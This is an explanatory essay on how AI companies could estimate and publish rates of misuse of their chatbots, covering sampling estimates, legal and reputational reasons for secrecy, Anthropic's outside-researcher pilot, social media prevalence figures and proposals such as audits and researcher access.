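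In the pilot, the outside researchers couldn't read the Claude conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic's own teams avoid such mistakes by rewriting their questions over several weeks. The company considered this impractical for outsiders, since staff would have had to repeat the privacy review after every rewrite.

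Uncertainty about how much misuse occurs is a reason to publish a range rather than nothing, and providers can calculate one without checking millions of conversations. For example, a classifier might flag 5,000 out of 10 million conversations. If reviewers check 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find 200 cases of real misuse, that suggests about 1,000 cases among all 5,000. If they also check 10,000 unflagged conversations and find one case, that suggests roughly another 1,000 among all the unflagged conversations. This second estimate is very rough because it rests on a single case, and the true number of unflagged cases could easily be anywhere from 25 to 5,600.

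The provider could then report that between about 100 and 660 conversations per million involve misuse. The range is wide, but the public would learn far more from it than from the total number of bans. Most of the uncertainty is about how many cases the classifier missed, so checking more unflagged conversations would narrow the range. The estimate also depends on reviewers recognising misuse.

Developers whose customers run the models themselves have a better excuse, because they may have nothing to sample.

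### Lawsuits and reputation

Providers may withhold misuse rates for fear of lawsuits, but this is an inference, because none has publicly given that reason. Wan and colleagues suggest that the same fear may explain why companies publish more about what their models can do than about their risks. If a provider announced that it had missed thousands of violent conversations last year, anyone who sued it over an attack could use that as evidence. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits against OpenAI already depend partly on what the company knew.

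Statistics can also help a defendant. In that case, OpenAI is defending itself with its own count of the requests ChatGPT refused. But OpenAI chose that figure after the lawsuits began, whereas a company that publishes a rate every six months has to publish unfavorable rates too.

Companies may also withhold these statistics to protect their reputations. This is also an inference, with some support from outside the companies. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, by the technology advisory firm Forrester, describes threat reports as valuable but also as marketing. In Forrester's view, AI companies want to show potential customers that they detected an attack, stopped it and improved their defences. Publishing the share of misuse they missed would give those customers the opposite impression.

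Publishing a misuse rate could also hurt the reputations of the companies that monitor most closely. Suppose that misuse makes up 100 of every million conversations at each of two companies, and that one detects 80 of them while the other detects 20. If both publish what they detect, the first appears to have four times as much misuse as the second. It may well get worse press coverage as a result, so neither company would want to publish first.

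Reputation and legal risk seem to explain the published record better than the other reasons. A company could publish a worldwide rate for a few broad types of misuse without compromising privacy, security or its competitive position, and it could give a range to account for measurement problems. Companies instead mostly publish evidence that they acted, such as bans and disrupted operations. When Anthropic (2025) opened its Transparency Hub, it chose five kinds of figure: banned accounts, appeals, successful appeals, child-safety reports and government requests. It called them a starting point and promised to keep expanding its reporting.

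This explanation has exceptions. Anthropic has described several failures of its own safeguards, and in the pilot it let outsiders publish findings that might be unfavorable to it.

### What Anthropic held back in its pilot

The table shows how much Anthropic's staff removed or edited when they reviewed the clusters from open-ended questions.

| Research group | Clusters removed or edited | Conversations in those clusters |
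|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it shared the vast majority of the findings about misuse and withheld only those that described how people got around its safeguards, rather than what they were trying to do. Each time staff changed or removed a cluster, they gave the researchers a brief reason.

These small percentages don't show how much of the misuse data Anthropic withheld, because they are shares of all the clusters, most of which probably had nothing to do with misuse. If 5% of Stanford's clusters had described misuse, and all the changes and removals had been among those, Anthropic would have changed or removed more than a third of the misuse clusters. The true share is probably much lower, judging by Anthropic's description and because staff also looked for privacy and quality problems. A separate count for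 clusters about misuse would show it.

The affected clusters were also larger than average. Stanford's made up 1.9% of clusters but 4.28% of conversations, so they averaged more than twice as many conversations as a typical cluster. The Oxford figures exclude one question, whose results Anthropic removed because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had made them misleading.

Anthropic's agreements with the groups gave it the right to review four things:

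- the privacy of users
- information that could help people break its usage policies
- its own confidential information
- the accuracy of the research

The company had no say over the rest of the content and promised that the groups could publish findings inconvenient for it. After reading the first drafts, it asked the groups for some corrections to how they described its analysis system.

The right to protect confidential information is potentially the broadest of the four. A company could use it to withhold the number of users, the amount of traffic or a classifier's error rate, all of which a study of misuse would need. Anthropic doesn't report using it this way, and none of the three groups set out to measure misuse, so the pilot didn't test how far the right extends. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which wants such research to happen, had the final say on what to share. Researchers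 couldn't have checked a decision they disagreed with, because only Anthropic had the original text.

Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted to tolerate the problems of a first attempt. That was sensible for a pilot, but it shows little about how the company would treat a critic or a group that wanted to measure its failures.

The pilot also leaves open how to handle business data, because it excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. Its main privacy protection was a minimum number of conversations and accounts per cluster. This protects individuals fairly well, but 500 accounts in a cluster may all belong to one bank. Many business contracts also limit what a provider may do with a customer's text, and under zero data retention there may be no text to study. A pilot for business data would need customers' consent, and those with something to hide would presumably refuse.

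### How social media companies do it

Social media companies have published misuse rates for years. In its first report on enforcing its rules, published in May 2018, Facebook estimated that 7 to 9 of every 10,000 views on the site were of content that broke its rules on nudity. Facebook calls this figure prevalence and estimates it by having reviewers check a random sample of views, so it includes material that the company's detectors missed. YouTube has published a similar rate for its videos.

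Wan and colleagues modelled their usage-policy indicators partly on reports like these. Meta, which owns Facebook, publishes such figures for its social media platforms but not for its AI models.

Prevalence is a less suitable measure for chatbots than for social media. On Facebook, a harmful post does more harm the more people see it, so it makes sense to count views. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who may be the person causing the harm. One request for malware could lead to a thousand break-ins or to none, and a rate per million conversations counts both the same. AI providers would therefore have to report severity separately.

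Outsiders can also check social media figures to some extent, since many posts are public and researchers can collect their own samples. They can't do this with private chats, so AI companies' figures are harder to verify, which arguably increases the need for independent checks.

### Proposals for publishing more

The most common proposal is for developers to publish a standard set of figures. Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* recommends publishing data on policy violations, safety incidents, the total time people spend chatting, and usage by place, industry and purpose. With figures for both violations and total use, readers could calculate a violation rate.

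For child safety, the Tech Coalition suggests a narrower set of statistics, covering the material and accounts a company acted against and the reports it made to outside authorities. It encourages AI companies to count separately the cases that came from their own testers, who try to make the model break its rules. Otherwise, a company could raise its total by testing more.

The main objection to a standard rate is that companies can use the same label for figures produced by different methods, as Amazon's child-safety reports showed. A standard rate could also reward a company for weak monitoring, because it would find less misuse to report. To prevent this, the standard would have to require every company to check a random sample of conversations, including unflagged ones, and publish the sample's size.

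Auditors could confirm that a company had followed the standard. Meta hired the accounting firm EY to examine its enforcement figures for late 2021, and EY judged them fairly stated. An auditor of an AI company could recheck part of the sample without publishing any of it. However, an audit only establishes that a company counted correctly by its own definition. If the definition of fraud left out romance scams, an audited figure would omit the dating-app studio's 25,000 customers. Auditors would also have to read private conversations, which customers may dislike more than the provider's staff reading them.

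Giving researchers access would let them ask questions that neither companies nor auditors had thought of. Anthropic is inviting researchers to express interest in further studies, but it isn't sure how many it can support. It paid for the analysis in the pilot, which it found expensive to run and slow by its standards. The main objection is that the provider controls which researchers get access and what they see. The EU's Digital Services Act could reduce that control, because it lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines, which now include ChatGPT's search function.

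AI companies could also share more with one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to exchange information about flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, threats involving unauthorised access to models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute found the details of how members use the agreement unclear, and saw no public evidence that xAI systematically shares such information with other companies.

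Most of the reasons for secrecy don't apply when companies share information privately, because they don't have to tell attackers, customers or the press, but the public is left no better informed. Partnership on AI objects that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly favour disclosure "behind closed doors", which can't create the accountability that published statistics can. The forum's members could meet part of this objection by publishing how many warnings they exchange each year and how many led to a ban. These counts would be hard to interpret, though, since a company might receive few warnings because its users rarely misuse its systems or because its rivals don't share what they find.
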